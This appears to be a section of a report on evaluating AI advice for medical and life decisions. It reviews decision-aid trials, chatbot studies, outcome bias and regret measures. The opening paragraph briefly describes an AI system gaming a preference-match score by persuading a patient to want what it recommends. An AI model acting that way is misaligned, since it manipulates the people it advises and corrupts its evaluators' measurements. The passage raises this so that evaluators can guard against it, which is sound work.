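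The simple match is especially easy for an AI system to exploit. It can get a perfect score by asking the woman what she wants and recommending that. It could also persuade her to want what it recommends, which would look like a match if the evaluator asked for her preference only afterwards. The evaluator should record her goals and preferred treatment both before and after she sees the advice. If her preference has changed, the evaluator can ask why. Learning that recovery takes months is a good reason to change her mind, provided it's true, but the system sounding very sure is not.

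She should also take the knowledge test both before and after getting the advice, since she may already have known most of the answers. As with a hidden rubric, the developer shouldn't see the questions in advance. When the advice is personalised, the evaluator should ask separately about patients in general and about patients like her. Suppose one question is how many of 100 people will have a serious complication, and the correct answer in the standard key is five. If the system has correctly told the woman that her own risk is nearer 15 in 100 because of her other illnesses, and she repeats that figure, she will be marked wrong.

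The evaluator also has to decide which option to compare with her values. Clinical studies usually use the treatment the patient received, which makes sense for judging a hospital. An AI system doesn't control waiting lists or insurance, so its score should depend on what she chose after reading the advice. The evaluator can still record the treatment she received, to see whether her choice changed after she saw her surgeon.

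The evaluator can skip the regression and use the woman's own trade-offs, as in the earlier calculation of expected utility, to check whether she chose the option with the higher total. This removes the circularity and lets recovery time count for as much as she says it does. But it brings back the doubt about whether her ratings are stable enough to measure, so the evaluator shouldn't count either choice as a mismatch when the totals are as close as the second woman's.

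Sepucha and Fowler also score the conversation, with one point each for discussing the reasons for a treatment, discussing the reasons against it, asking whether the patient wanted it, and explaining that she had a choice. They normally have to rely on patients' memories, although in a study of breast cancer consultations these generally agreed with tape recordings. Scoring the conversation is easier with a chatbot because the evaluator can read the transcript.

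### Choices with no agreed list of facts

Those four questions about the conversation would also work for the man with the job offer, since they hardly depend on the subject. But the evaluator needs to ask about his particular decision. When Sepucha and Fowler's team asked people about decisions in general over the past year, the answers bunched near the top of the scale, so the team learned little from them.

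The knowledge test is much harder to transfer. Nobody has reviewed the evidence on moving to his city for this job, and a list of facts that suits him may be useless to the next person. An evaluator could still borrow the method that produced the knee questionnaire. Recruiters, financial advisers and people who have moved for work could rate the importance of different kinds of fact, such as pay after tax, housing costs, the notice period and what happens if the job ends early. The evaluator would then take the correct answers from the man's contract and local prices, and test whether he knows them after reading the advice.

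A knowledge score covers only facts that somebody can look up. Whether the person's partner will find work is a forecast, so the evaluator can ask him for a probability and compare it with the best available estimate, but shouldn't mark him wrong for being a few percentage points away. There is no answer key for how much he will miss his friends. A high knowledge score would mean that he understood the contract and the costs, and the evaluator should report that instead of calling him "informed".

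To measure whether a choice matched the person's values, the evaluator can ask someone with a job offer to rate their own reasons before reading the advice, then calculate a dissonance score from the reasons against the option they chose. A single score would mean little by itself, because nobody else with the same offer is available for comparison. The evaluator could randomly assign many people with different job offers to get advice from one of two systems, and compare the average scores. Even then, a lower average would show better advice only if the people also knew the facts, since a system could lower it by steering everyone towards the option they had the fewest doubts about.

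## What trials of clinical decision aids found

Medical researchers have run more than 200 randomized trials comparing decision aids with ordinary care for people facing a medical choice. Evaluators of AI advice can learn from these trials which measures change when people get extra help, and by how much.

### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, first published a review of these trials in 2003. For the latest version, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), Stacey, Lewis and colleagues combined 209 trials with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, and nine trials dealt with joint replacement. The table compares people who had an aid with people who had usual care. The 95% confidence interval is the range of average effects that fits the data reasonably well. The last column shows how certain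 the reviewers rated the evidence.

| Measure | Effect of an aid | 95% confidence interval | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0–100) | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed (0–100) | 10.0 points lower | 7.7 to 12.3 lower | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about values (0–100) | 7.9 points lower | 6.0 to 9.7 lower | 55 | High |
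| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 | High |
| Informed choice that matched the person's values | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret (0–100) | 1.2 points lower | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher | 22 | High |

People who used a decision aid answered about one more question correctly on an eight-question test than people who received usual care. Usual care could mean general information or nothing at all, so it isn't surprising that people given the facts knew more. An AI system would probably also beat usual care, so an evaluator would learn more by comparing it with a good leaflet.

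The results for people's feelings need more caution than the knowledge scores because participants usually know whether they received an aid, which could affect how informed they say they feel. In 161 of the 209 trials, the reports were too vague for the reviewers to judge whether participants and staff knew who was in which group.

For personal decisions, the most important result is the ratio of 1.75 for informed choices that matched the person's values. Only 21 trials measured this, which is why Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* has only moderate confidence in it. The ratio may also exaggerate how much the aids improved the match. To pass measures such as the Danish informed patient-centred score, a person must both be well informed and choose in line with their values. If 40% of people are well informed without an aid, 75% choose in line with their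 values, and the two are unrelated, then 30% pass. If an aid raises the well-informed share to 70% without improving the match, 52.5% pass, which is 1.75 times as many. An evaluator should therefore publish knowledge and matching separately as well as together.

The aids hardly changed regret. The confidence interval excludes an average reduction of more than about three points out of 100, so this is good evidence of little or no effect, not just a lack of evidence. (Regret is hard to interpret in any case, because it also depends on how things turned out.)

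*Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare?* (Jordan, 2024), a summary of the review, reports that no study measured preference-linked health outcomes. For the first woman with a bad knee, such an outcome would be whether she could walk in the mountains again, which was why she wanted surgery. An evaluator therefore can't learn from these trials whether people with better decision scores get more of what they wanted.

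As of August 2026, Cochrane still listed the 2024 version as current. Its evidence ends in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Exercises that break a decision into parts

Some decision aids break a person's values into parts, much as a delegated system does with a decision. Witteman and colleagues estimated that values clarification exercises reduced mismatched choices by about four per hundred (confidence interval two to six), so about 25 people have to do an exercise for one of them to avoid a mismatch. Only 11 of the 43 trials they reviewed contributed to this estimate.

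Formal decision analysis did best. It uses a person's ratings to calculate how well each option fits them, much as the knee tree's priorities branch and combining step do.

A set of experiments in the review helps separate the two steps. People imagined having colon cancer and choosing between two operations. Neither rating the features nor going through the pros and cons improved the match between people's values and choices. Versions of the exercise that also calculated which operation fitted the person's answers did improve it. This suggests that a system should show a person how her priorities bear on the options instead of only repeating those priorities.

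The wider evidence is mixed on whether exercises work better when they show people how the options fit their values. In the five trials that compared exercises directly with each other, those with this feature did slightly better. But across all the pooled trials, they did not do significantly better than those without it.

Decision analysis may also have an unfair advantage. The model shows a person which option fits her ratings, and the researchers then check whether her choice fits what she said she valued, so someone who just follows the model's result will usually count as matched. Witteman and colleagues raise this possibility and also warn that an exercise with a fixed list of features may not let people add their own, such as the second woman's worry about recovery. An evaluator can avoid this by asking about a person's values separately and including an open question about anything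 else that matters to her.

Unstructured conversation did not produce strong results in these trials, so chatting with an AI system won't necessarily clarify anyone's values. Of the 43 trials, 18 used hypothetical decisions, and those trials heavily influenced the main findings. Some trials also did not test participants' knowledge, so some people may have matched their choices to values that rested on mistakes.

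### Better matched but no clearer

In the lung cancer experiment by Yılmaz and colleagues, comparing pairs of made-up treatments improved the match but not people's sense of clarity. The experiment had three groups. One group only read about the two options, surgery and a precise form of radiotherapy, and a second also ranked six features by importance. The third compared 12 pairs, with a computer using their earlier answers to select later pairs, a method called adaptive conjoint analysis. Afterwards the third group saw which features mattered most to them, but not which treatment fitted best.

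The third group had about 2.4 times the odds of preferring the treatment that fitted their top priority compared with those who only read, and 1.9 times the odds compared with those who ranked. However, the third group averaged 81 out of 100 for feeling clear about their values, compared with 82 for those who only read and 85 for those who ranked. Decisional conflict was slightly higher in the third group, but that difference could be due to chance.

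Scores above 80 left little room for improvement. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that just reading about the treatments may have made people mistakenly feel that they knew what mattered to them. If so, an evaluator who asks only "Are you clear about what matters to you?" will miss a real improvement.

The researchers also measured priorities differently across the groups. They inferred the third group's top priority from the paired comparisons but took the other groups' priorities from a ranking. The group that only read did its ranking after stating a preference. Some of the difference in matching may therefore come from these differences in measurement. An evaluator comparing two AI systems should ask both groups the same questions at the same point.

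The average also combined opposite effects. People who compared pairs felt less conflicted than those who only read if they considered themselves bad with numbers, but more conflicted if they considered themselves good with numbers. This analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason to check whether a system helps some users and makes others worse off.

### An AI aid and a surprising gap in knee function

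Jayakumar and colleagues tested their AI-based aid for knee surgery at one clinic in Texas. All 201 patients in the analysis had advanced osteoarthritis and received the same educational material. Half also rated their preferences and got a personal prediction of the benefits and risks of surgery, which they and the surgeon reviewed before the consultation.

Patients answered questions about how the surgeon had discussed the decision, which gave a process score averaging 84.4 out of 100 with the full aid and 71.4 with education alone. With the full aid, 91% of patients received the treatment they preferred, compared with 76% with education alone. The researchers left out the questionnaire's knowledge test, partly because it concentrates on surgery, so the trial can't show whether patients given the full aid knew more.

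The most striking result was in knee health, scored on a scale where 100 is perfect. The groups with and without the aid both started at about 37. After three months their scores were similar, at 51.4 with the aid and 48.3 without. After six to nine months the scores were 69.5 with the aid and 47.0 without.

Surgery can't explain most of this gap. In the aid group, 24.8% of patients had a knee replacement, compared with 15.0% in the other group, and that difference could be due to chance. To account for the whole gap, each extra operation would have had to raise a patient's score by more than 200 points on a 100-point scale. Within the aid group, patients who had surgery and those who didn't also ended up with very similar scores.

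Three quarters of the group had no operation, so most of the gap must come from patients treated without surgery, even if the aid directed surgery to those who would benefit most. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged, more realistic in their expectations and more likely to stick to their treatment, but they don't report how well patients stuck to it. It is also unclear why one session before a consultation would make almost no difference after three months and a very large one a few months later. The researchers point out that recovery from surgery takes time, but this applies only to the minority who had surgery.

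The design leaves room for other explanations. Patients and surgeons knew who had received the aid, and patients rated their own knees, in person or by telephone. Two of the researchers had helped develop the aid, and one of them was also one of the two surgeons. Neither had a personal financial interest in it, but their university has a royalty agreement with the company behind it. None of this proves bias, and the gap is too large to plausibly be chance. But another team's personalized knee aid showed no clear benefit for quality of life, satisfaction or regret in a randomized trial. An evaluator shouldn't credit the 22 points to the aid until a trial at several clinics finds a similar gap, with scores collected by staff who don't know which patients received the aid.

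After six to nine months, regret averaged 18.2 out of 100 with the aid and 27.2 without. After three months, when the two groups' knees were in similar condition, their regret was similar too. The aid group may have had less regret later only because their knees were better by then.

### Twenty Danish surgeons

In the Texas trial, the same two surgeons saw patients from both groups. They could have treated the groups differently, or used what they learned from the aid with everybody. Pedersen and colleagues avoided this by randomizing 20 surgeons instead of individual patients. Ten had three hours of training and used a booklet about the options during consultations, while the other ten worked as usual. The analysis included 581 patients with severe osteoarthritis of the hip or knee.

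About the same share of patients were both well informed and given the treatment they preferred whether they received the booklet (43%) or not (44%). The table shows the other results beside those from Texas, with the aid group first in each pair.

| Measure | Texas, AI aid | Denmark, booklet |
|---|---|---|
| Process score (0–100) | 84.4 and 71.4 | 63.3 and 60.1 |
| Received the preferred treatment | 91% and 76% | 71% and 74% |
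| Had surgery | 25% and 15% | 79% and 88% |
| Length of consultation in minutes | 24.0 and 22.5 | 29.4 and 25.5 |

In the Danish trial, only the extra four minutes was a larger difference than chance would easily explain. Pedersen and colleagues call the trial inconclusive because nobody has established how large a difference in decision quality would matter to patients. But the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups was 0.7 to 1.2, and even the upper end is well below Cochrane's average of 1.75.

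Several things could explain the contrast. Danish patients had usually tried other treatments before seeing a surgeon, and many arrived wanting an operation. They also first saw the booklet during the consultation, so they had little time to think about it. The surgeons in the usual-care group knew about the study and may have explained more than they normally would. These explanations would apply to AI advice too. Someone who has already decided to take a job may learn little from a good reply, and someone who has to answer at once can't reflect on it.

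The match between preference and treatment hardly changed, but one week after the consultation, 65% of patients in the booklet group preferred surgery, compared with 76% in the usual-care group. Surgeons had scheduled operations for 65% of the booklet group and 87% of the usual-care group. The booklet may have led some patients to reconsider, but this wouldn't show up in a score for matching if their preferences and treatments changed together.

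But the surgeons already knew which group they were in when they decided whom to enrol. Knee patients in the booklet group rated their health at a median of 65 out of 100, compared with 50 in the usual-care group, so the booklet patients may have needed surgery less. Evaluators of AI systems can avoid this problem by enrolling people before assigning them to a system.

### Trials with language models

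Few randomized trials have tested language models as decision aids. Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026), in *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, randomly assigned 125 patients with pelvic floor problems to use ChatGPT-4o before a clinic visit, after it, or not at all. Decisional conflict was low in all three groups and did not differ between them immediately or three months later. Understanding of the diagnosis and satisfaction with the visit were also similar.

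This is weak evidence about what a well-designed system could do. Patients asked whatever they liked, and nothing required the chatbot to set out the options or ask about their values. Its replies were also written at a late high school reading level. GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, but conflict was already low, and a better model wouldn't have changed that.

People don't necessarily benefit from using a model that can answer correctly on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, people who used language models identified the relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

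A pilot of another chatbot, for people considering genetic tests for inherited cancer, had the opposite pattern of results from the conjoint exercise. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports lower average decisional conflict with the chatbot than with enhanced usual care (33 versus 53 out of 100) and lower average regret (18 versus 37). Yet both groups ended with knowledge scores of about four out of ten. The trial was too small to settle anything, but whether the chatbot looked successful depended on whether an evaluator measured feelings or knowledge.

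*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* reports a feasibility study, without random assignment, in which rheumatologists judged a language model's replies. They considered most of the replies acceptably safe, but agreement on which treatment to recommend was low. The paper concludes that the system isn't ready to recommend treatments on its own.

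Two other trials use comparisons that would suit delegated systems. *Effectiveness of an Interactive Consulting System to Enhance Patients' Decision-making* (2023), a registered trial for cataract patients, compares a language-model chatbot with decision aid booklets, which tests whether conversation adds anything to written information. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares structured AI agents with a chatbot given minimal instructions. An equivalent trial of the knee tree would give some people advice from the full tree and others a direct answer from the same model. Any difference would come from splitting up the question rather than from the model's general ability.

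### Choosing measures that can detect a difference

Better information improves knowledge more reliably than other outcomes, provided that the comparison group hasn't received the same facts. Its effect on decisional conflict is less reliable. In the kidney care trial *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, patients' average conflict score fell from 43 to 9 after counselling with an aid and from 57 to 10 after counselling without it. After adjustment, the aid made no difference. Without a control group, the aid would have appeared very effective, and an evaluator who only questions people before and after they use an AI system could easily make the same mistake.

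Decision aids sometimes improve one outcome but not another. *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* describes two earlier trials in which web-based aids improved knowledge but did not reduce conflict compared with a leaflet or pamphlet. In *Impact of a Digital Decision Aid*, a trial in Hong Kong, people choosing a treatment for depression felt less conflicted after using an aid but were no more satisfied with their decision.

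Satisfaction scores are often already too high to rise much. In Texas, patients rated the consultation 9.7 out of 10 with the aid and 9.5 without it. Scores on a questionnaire about how hard the surgeon had tried to explain and listen were also nearly identical, averaging 25.6 and 25.0 out of 27, even though the process scores differed by 13 points. An evaluator can check for this in advance by trying the questions on a few dozen people who have had no help from the system. If nearly all of them choose the top answer to a question, it can't detect an improvement.

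The match between values and choices is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but measuring it takes a much larger trial. Suppose 26% of people make a choice that doesn't match their values, as in the Danish usual-care group, and a better system cuts this by four percentage points, the average effect in Witteman and colleagues' review. An evaluator would need about 1,800 people per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting Cochrane's average gain in knowledge would take only about 90 people per group, if scores have a standard deviation of 28 points, as in an American study that Pedersen and colleagues cite. Two good AI systems will probably differ less than a decision aid and usual care do, and halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

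With small samples and many measures, some results will look impressive by luck. Jayakumar and colleagues measured 13 outcomes. If an aid had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level would be 49%. Their five significant results survived a correction for this. An evaluator should apply a similar correction and name the main measure before the trial starts. Averaging all the measures into one score would be a mistake, because a gain in certainty could then offset a lack of knowledge.

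## Later outcomes, regret and the user's own rating

Most decision-aid trials measure what people know, feel and choose within weeks of getting help. An evaluator can also ask later how things went, for example whether the woman with the bad knee can walk without pain after a year, or whether the man who took the job is glad he moved. The evaluator can learn almost nothing about the quality of the advice from one person's outcome, even though this seems like the obvious test.

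### Why one result says so little

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Each student rated both versions, and many said they had remembered and repeated their first rating, which probably reduced the gap.

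Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people, each of whom read about either a success or a failure. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey had asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, yet those seven showed the bias too. Most people in the 2023 study thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 leaned toward the view that they shouldn't, and even their average rating was higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

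Participants might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated his choice to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So the result of the option he turned down also affected how they judged his thinking.

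Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes relevant. If an evaluator can't tell what an adviser knew, a bad result is some evidence that the adviser overlooked a risk. This matters less for a delegated system that keeps every sub-question and reply, because the evaluator can read them to see what information the system had. Outcomes also become informative over a series of similar decisions.

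A single outcome is weak evidence of which system gives better advice. Suppose one system's advice ends well 75% of the time and another's 70% of the time, and the evaluator doesn't know which is which. One good result raises the probability that the system behind it is the better one from 50% to 52%, while one bad result lowers it from 50% to 45%.

People tend to investigate advice when it ends badly. A reviewer who knows about the bad result will probably find a fault in the record. A fairer audit would include equal numbers of cases that ended well and badly, and hide the results from reviewers.

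### How many results it takes

With enough cases, luck averages out. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of people for whom each system's advice ends well, the number of people needed per system is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 75% and 70%, the formula gives about 1,250 people per system. With 100 people per system, the worse system would score higher about one time in five.

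This assumes everybody acts on the advice. If half would have done the same anyway, the gap shrinks to 2.5 percentage points and the trial needs nearly 5,000 people per system.

An evaluator can compare two systems' recommendations with a smaller trial by including only the people for whom the systems recommend different options. Two good systems will often agree, and the people for whom they agree add noise to the comparison without adding much information. Suppose the systems disagree for one person in five, and all of the five-point gap between them comes from those people. Among them, the gap is 25 points, say 75% compared with 50%, and about 55 people per system are enough. The evaluator would run both systems on about 550 people, pick out the 110 or so for whom they disagree, and randomly choose which system's advice each of those people sees. This design misses any benefit that comes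 from how a system explains its advice rather than from which option it recommends.

### What goes wrong without random assignment

Comparing people who happened to use different systems, or people who followed a system's advice with people who ignored it, is not a fair substitute for a trial. A patient who picks a slow, thorough system may also be more diligent about her exercises. A patient who declined recommended surgery may have done so because her heart was too weak for the anaesthetic, and her poor health a year later would then make the advice look good.

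Data from Luettgau and colleagues show how misleading the second comparison can be. They ran their trial of GPT-4o in July 2025 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The 2,302 participants first chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation.

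One condition was the chat about hobbies. The other eight combined three variations in the model's instructions: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete actions or general advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details. Participants filled in questionnaires about mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later. About 95% came back for the last round. The researchers combined the answers into a single well-being score, and the table shows how much more this score had improved by the last round in the group named first.

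| Comparison | Random? | Difference in improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice or hobby chat | Yes | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advice with or without personal details | Yes | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) |
| Followed or didn't follow personal advice | No | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed or didn't follow hobby advice | No | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

Following a suggestion about a hobby went with at least as large an improvement as following GPT-4o's advice about health, work and relationships, so the third row alone doesn't show that the advice did people good. People who are ready to change something may both follow suggestions and feel better, or some participants may have reported both because they thought the researchers wanted that. The comparison in the first row avoids this problem because it includes everyone in each group, whether or not they followed a suggestion.

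### What the British trial can say about the advice

Adding personal details to the instructions raised the share of people who reported following advice about a problem from 73.6% to 77.7%, both well above the hobby group's 59.5%. The instructions on safety and concreteness made no clear difference. People were no less likely to follow advice when more was at stake, and 62% of those with the most serious problems said they had followed it.

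Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. Averages can hide harm to a minority, so the researchers also counted people whose answers on depression or anxiety had clearly worsened. About 6% to 8% had, with similar rates in every condition.

The trial doesn't show that the advice was poor. The researchers compared advice with a friendly chat, and gave no group deliberately worse advice. A man who took a suggestion to have a mole checked may have benefited greatly without feeling any happier three weeks later. The hobby group had also answered the 16 questions about a personal problem, which may have prompted some of them to deal with it. Every group had a conversation, so the trial can't show whether both kinds of chat helped or neither did.

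If advice improved general well-being over a few weeks by much more than a hobby chat did on average, a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected it. The comparison between advice with and without personal details is closer to what an evaluator of two systems needs, because the groups differed only in which version of the advice they got. The difference in outcomes was small, and even the personalised advice left people no better off than the hobby chat.

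The trial's direct evidence about quality is that only 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful. Luettgau and colleagues flagged these messages with a grader they had trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and counsellors. These raters agreed poorly, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.35 depending on the subject, so the researchers discarded the least consistent raters and the most disputed replies. The grader then classified 96% of test replies correctly, but the test also left out replies in the middle of the harm scale. Seriously harmful advice was probably rare, but the grader wasn't designed to separate good advice from mediocre advice.

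### Five days instead of one

People who use a chatbot for personal advice often go back to it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned people to a model with no personal information, one that received summaries of the earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

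After the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the advice than those in the group without personalisation. The memory group had no earlier conversations to draw on, so the instruction to personalise may have put people off more than any particular detail did. Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups, fastest in the questionnaire group. In the British trial, by contrast, personal details made people slightly more likely to follow advice after a single conversation.

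Personalisation made no difference to how much people regretted what they had shared or decided during the study. But the study lasted five days, which is too short to see how most decisions about a relationship turn out, so this is weak evidence of whether they chose well. A less expected result was that, by the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. Comfort with asking people had fallen in the group without personalisation and in the memory group, but not in the questionnaire group. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so we can't be certain that the conversations caused the fall. If they did, an evaluator who grades replies one at a time would miss this effect.

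### Tossing a coin over a job

In *Heads or Tails* (2020), the University of Chicago economist Steven Levitt studied people who were willing to let a coin toss decide questions such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. Hardly anybody would let a researcher make a decision like that for them at random. In 2013 Levitt set up a website where people who couldn't make up their minds picked a question and tossed a virtual coin. Heads meant they should make the change, and tails meant they should leave things as they were. He analysed 22,511 tosses, 2,186 of them about quitting a job, and sent out surveys after two months and six months.

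On the important questions, people who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than people who got tails. Because the coin is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and Levitt could estimate the effect of the change itself. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\text{effect of changing}=\frac{\text{average happiness after heads}-\text{average happiness after tails}}{\text{share who changed after heads}-\text{share who changed after tails}}.$$

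After six months, making a change on an important decision raised happiness by an estimated 2.2 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 3.4. This estimate applies only to people undecided enough for a coin to sway them. If such people were choosing well, neither option should leave them happier on average, so Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about big changes.

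An evaluator could use the same method for AI advice. The system's recommendation would replace the coin, and the formula would estimate how following it affected the people it influenced. However, the estimate becomes very unstable when the advice influences few people. For "Should I move?", which is close to the question facing the man with the job offer, heads made people only 0.4 percentage points more likely to have moved after two months. Dividing by such a small number produced an estimated gain of 56 points on the ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451. Even for quitting a job, the interval for the six-month estimate ran from less than one point to almost ten.

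The participants were also unusual. Many were fans of Levitt's podcast and books, and all of them liked the idea of settling a dilemma with a coin. They reported their own choices and happiness, and many never answered the later survey. Levitt thought that people who obeyed the coin might have been more likely to reply, which would exaggerate the coin's influence on choices, but he saw less reason to expect a strong bias in the happiness estimates. The method also assumes that the coin affected happiness only through the choice, but someone who hoped for heads and got tails might have been unhappy about the toss itself.

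The timing of the follow-up also mattered. Two months after the toss, the estimated gain in happiness from an important change was only 0.6 points, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain at all. The British trial followed people for three weeks at most, so it could have missed benefits that take months to appear.

### What a regret score measures

After two months, Levitt asked people whether they had made the correct decision, as well as how happy they were. Their answers about the decision correlated only 0.18 with their happiness at the time and 0.10 with their happiness four months later. For less important decisions, such as joining a gym, making the change left people more convinced that they had chosen correctly but not measurably happier. Whether an evaluator found a benefit from these changes would therefore have depended on which question they asked.

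In medicine, the usual way to ask about the decision is the Decision Regret Scale, which OHRI's *Decision Regret Scale* describes as a measure of distress or remorse after a healthcare decision. A patient rates five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Three are favourable: the decision was right, it was wise, and she would make it again. The other two say that she regrets it and that it did her a lot of harm, and the scorer reverses her answers to these. The score is

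$$25\times(\text{average rating}-1),$$

which runs from 0 (no regret) to 100.

Lo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Associated with Decisional Regret After Shared Decision Making*, used the scale with 118 patients in Taipei three months after a knee replacement. They counted a score of 0 as no regret, 1 to 25 as mild regret and anything higher as moderate to severe regret. By this standard, about half of the patients had some regret. But a patient who chooses "agree" for every favourable statement and "disagree" for both unfavourable ones, rather than the "strongly" options, scores 25 and is counted as having mild regret. A quarter of the patients were in the mild group, and some of them may have regretted nothing. The higher scores, from 26% of the patients, are better evidence of regret.

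Patients with more knee pain and disability reported more regret. On an index of these symptoms, where higher is worse, patients without regret averaged 3.6 and those with moderate to severe regret averaged 8.0. Age, sex, education and weight were not clearly related to regret. All of these patients had received leaflets and a 20-minute interview about their values before the operation, and Lo and colleagues had no comparison group, so the study can't show whether this preparation reduced regret. The results do suggest that a regret score could mislead, because if two patients receive equally sound advice and one has a bad result, that patient will probably report more regret. Trials of decision aids, which do have comparison groups, found that the aids hardly changed regret.

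Psychologists separate regret about a result from regret about how one decided. According to *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality*, a study of people who had chosen between screening tests, regret felt before the result is known is probably about the decision process. People in the study who regretted their choice were also less likely to keep up with screening later. Asking the woman with the bad knee about regret in the week after she decides, and again a year later, could reduce the influence of luck, because her first answer can't depend on a result that doesn't exist yet.

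Some regret has little to do with the advice or the size of the loss. *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* describes evidence that people feel more regret when they came close to a better result. It also cites a finding that people's recent regrets tend to be about things they did, and their older ones about things they didn't do. If that holds for the man with the job offer, advice to move could look worse than advice to stay when his regret is measured after a month, but better when it is measured some years later.

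People also get used to what they have chosen. He may report no regret whether he moves and makes new friends or stays and gets a promotion. In Levitt's survey, most people said they would make the same choice again even with perfect foresight. The average answer for important decisions was 0.89, on a scale where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Low regret can therefore mean that the decision was good, that the person was lucky, or that they have adjusted to the result.

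### Whether outcomes are worth the wait

Supporters of measuring outcomes can point out that, of everything an evaluator scores, only outcomes are what people want from advice. The woman wants to walk in the mountains, not to have a well-calibrated tree or a high mark on a rubric. A system could do well on every earlier measure without improving anybody's life. The British trial, in which people widely followed mostly harmless advice, gives some support to this worry.

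Advice can also do harm that no grader would find in the reply, even if the reply is perfectly accurate. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analyse a person who gets AI advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. They prove that informative advice never makes the final choice worse on average when there are two possible states of the world, but can when there are three. In their example, a patient is mildly ill, severely ill, or has a condition that makes treatment harmful. Convincing advice may end the search for information even though further tests would have led to a better choice. The result is mathematical, not based on observations of real patients, and it leaves out the value of the effort saved. Still, someone who cancels a second opinion because a chatbot's answer sounded complete would fit the model.

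Scoring by later outcomes is expensive and slow, but a more serious problem is that someone has to choose which outcome counts. If operations relieve knee pain, a trial that measures only pain after a year will favour the system that recommends more of them, and will ignore the weeks of recovery in which a woman couldn't lift her sick husband. Measuring general well-being avoids the choice between pain and recovery, but well-being also depends on many other things in a person's life, so the effect of one decision is hard to detect.

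Counting how often things end well also rewards cautious advice. Baron and Hershey's gamble pays $240 on average but leaves one person in five with nothing, so an adviser who always recommends the certain $200 scores better. A cautious person may prefer the $200, but an evaluator who only counts successes applies that preference to everyone. It would be fairer to have each person rate the possible results beforehand and then score the result they got by their own rating. Those ratings may be unstable, though, and the man's may change once he has moved.

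These objections are good reasons not to judge each reply, or each new version of a system, by its outcomes, but they are weaker against an occasional large trial. An evaluator could randomly assign 2,500 people to a system with high rubric scores or one with low scores, and check a year later whether the people given the high-scoring system are better off by the standards they set themselves. If they aren't, the rubric may be measuring something that doesn't matter to them.

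### What people think of the advice at once

The easiest measure is to ask people what they think of the advice as soon as they have read it. This has an advantage over waiting, because luck in how the decision turns out can't yet affect their answer. The user also knows things that no expert does, such as whether the reply misunderstood her husband's illness.

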